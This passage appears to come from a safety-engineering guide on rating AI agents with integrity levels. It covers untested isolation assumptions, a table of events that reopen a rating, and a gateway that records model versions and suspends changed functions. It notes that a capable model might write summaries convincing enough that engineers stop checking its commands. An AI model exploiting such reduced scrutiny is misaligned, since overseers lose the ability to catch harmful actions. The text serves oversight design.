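Analysts can check for this problem by rating each function twice, with and without the assumed limit. If a sealed test is rated QM but the same test with internet access is rated ASIL D, the lower rating depends entirely on the isolation, so the developers should build and test the isolation to ASIL D. The company's protected backup is rated DAL A for the same reason.

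These incidents can't show how often boundaries fail, because people investigate cases where something went wrong. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed. But they do show that a company shouldn't lower an integrity level because of a limit it hasn't tested.

### Events that should reopen a rating

A rating applies to a particular agent in particular surroundings, so the company should decide in advance which changes will reopen it.

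| Event | What may no longer be true | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent meets its level, and approvers catch its mistakes | Tests of the agent and its approvers |
| New tool | The agent can cause only the effects on the list | The worst effect of each function, including combinations of tools |
| New permission | The worst effect is still the same, and the gateway can still prevent it | The FHA class and the gateway's limits |
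| New use | The task counts are right, and the analysts considered everyone who could be harmed | Exposure, severity and the operational design domain |
| Change outside the agent, such as moving the backups | The protections still work | Recovery exercises and the independence of each protection |
| Accident or near miss | The assumption that failed was sound | Every rating that relies on the same assumption |

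When the model is replaced, the old evidence that the agent meets its required level no longer applies. The new model doesn't lower that level, even if it makes fewer mistakes. A more capable model could also make the old hazard analysis incomplete. It might use the shell in ways the previous model couldn't, or write such convincing summaries that the engineer stops checking the commands.

Providers can change hosted models without notice, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* warns, so the company may not know that the model has changed. The paper's tool records the model, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the system description for every run, which makes some changes detectable but can't prevent them. The company's gateway could keep a similar record of the model version, instructions, tools and permissions. If any of these no longer matched the rated version, the gateway could suspend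 the affected functions until someone reviewed them.

This wouldn't detect a new use, because staff can ask for something different without changing any settings. The company would have to look for new uses in the task log. It could also set thresholds in advance, such as reviewing the exposure class if the agent runs production commands on more than 20 days in a month, which would be close to E4.

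Staff would be tempted to ignore the rule if every small change required a complete new analysis. Analysts can limit much of the work to what has changed. By Raeisdanaei and colleagues' arithmetic, a new tool with one command adds at most four unsafe control actions and 16 loss scenarios. Analysts must also check the new tool in combination with the existing tools.

Removing a tool can also require a review. If the agent loses the tool that lists completed refunds, it can do less but is more likely to pay the same refund twice.
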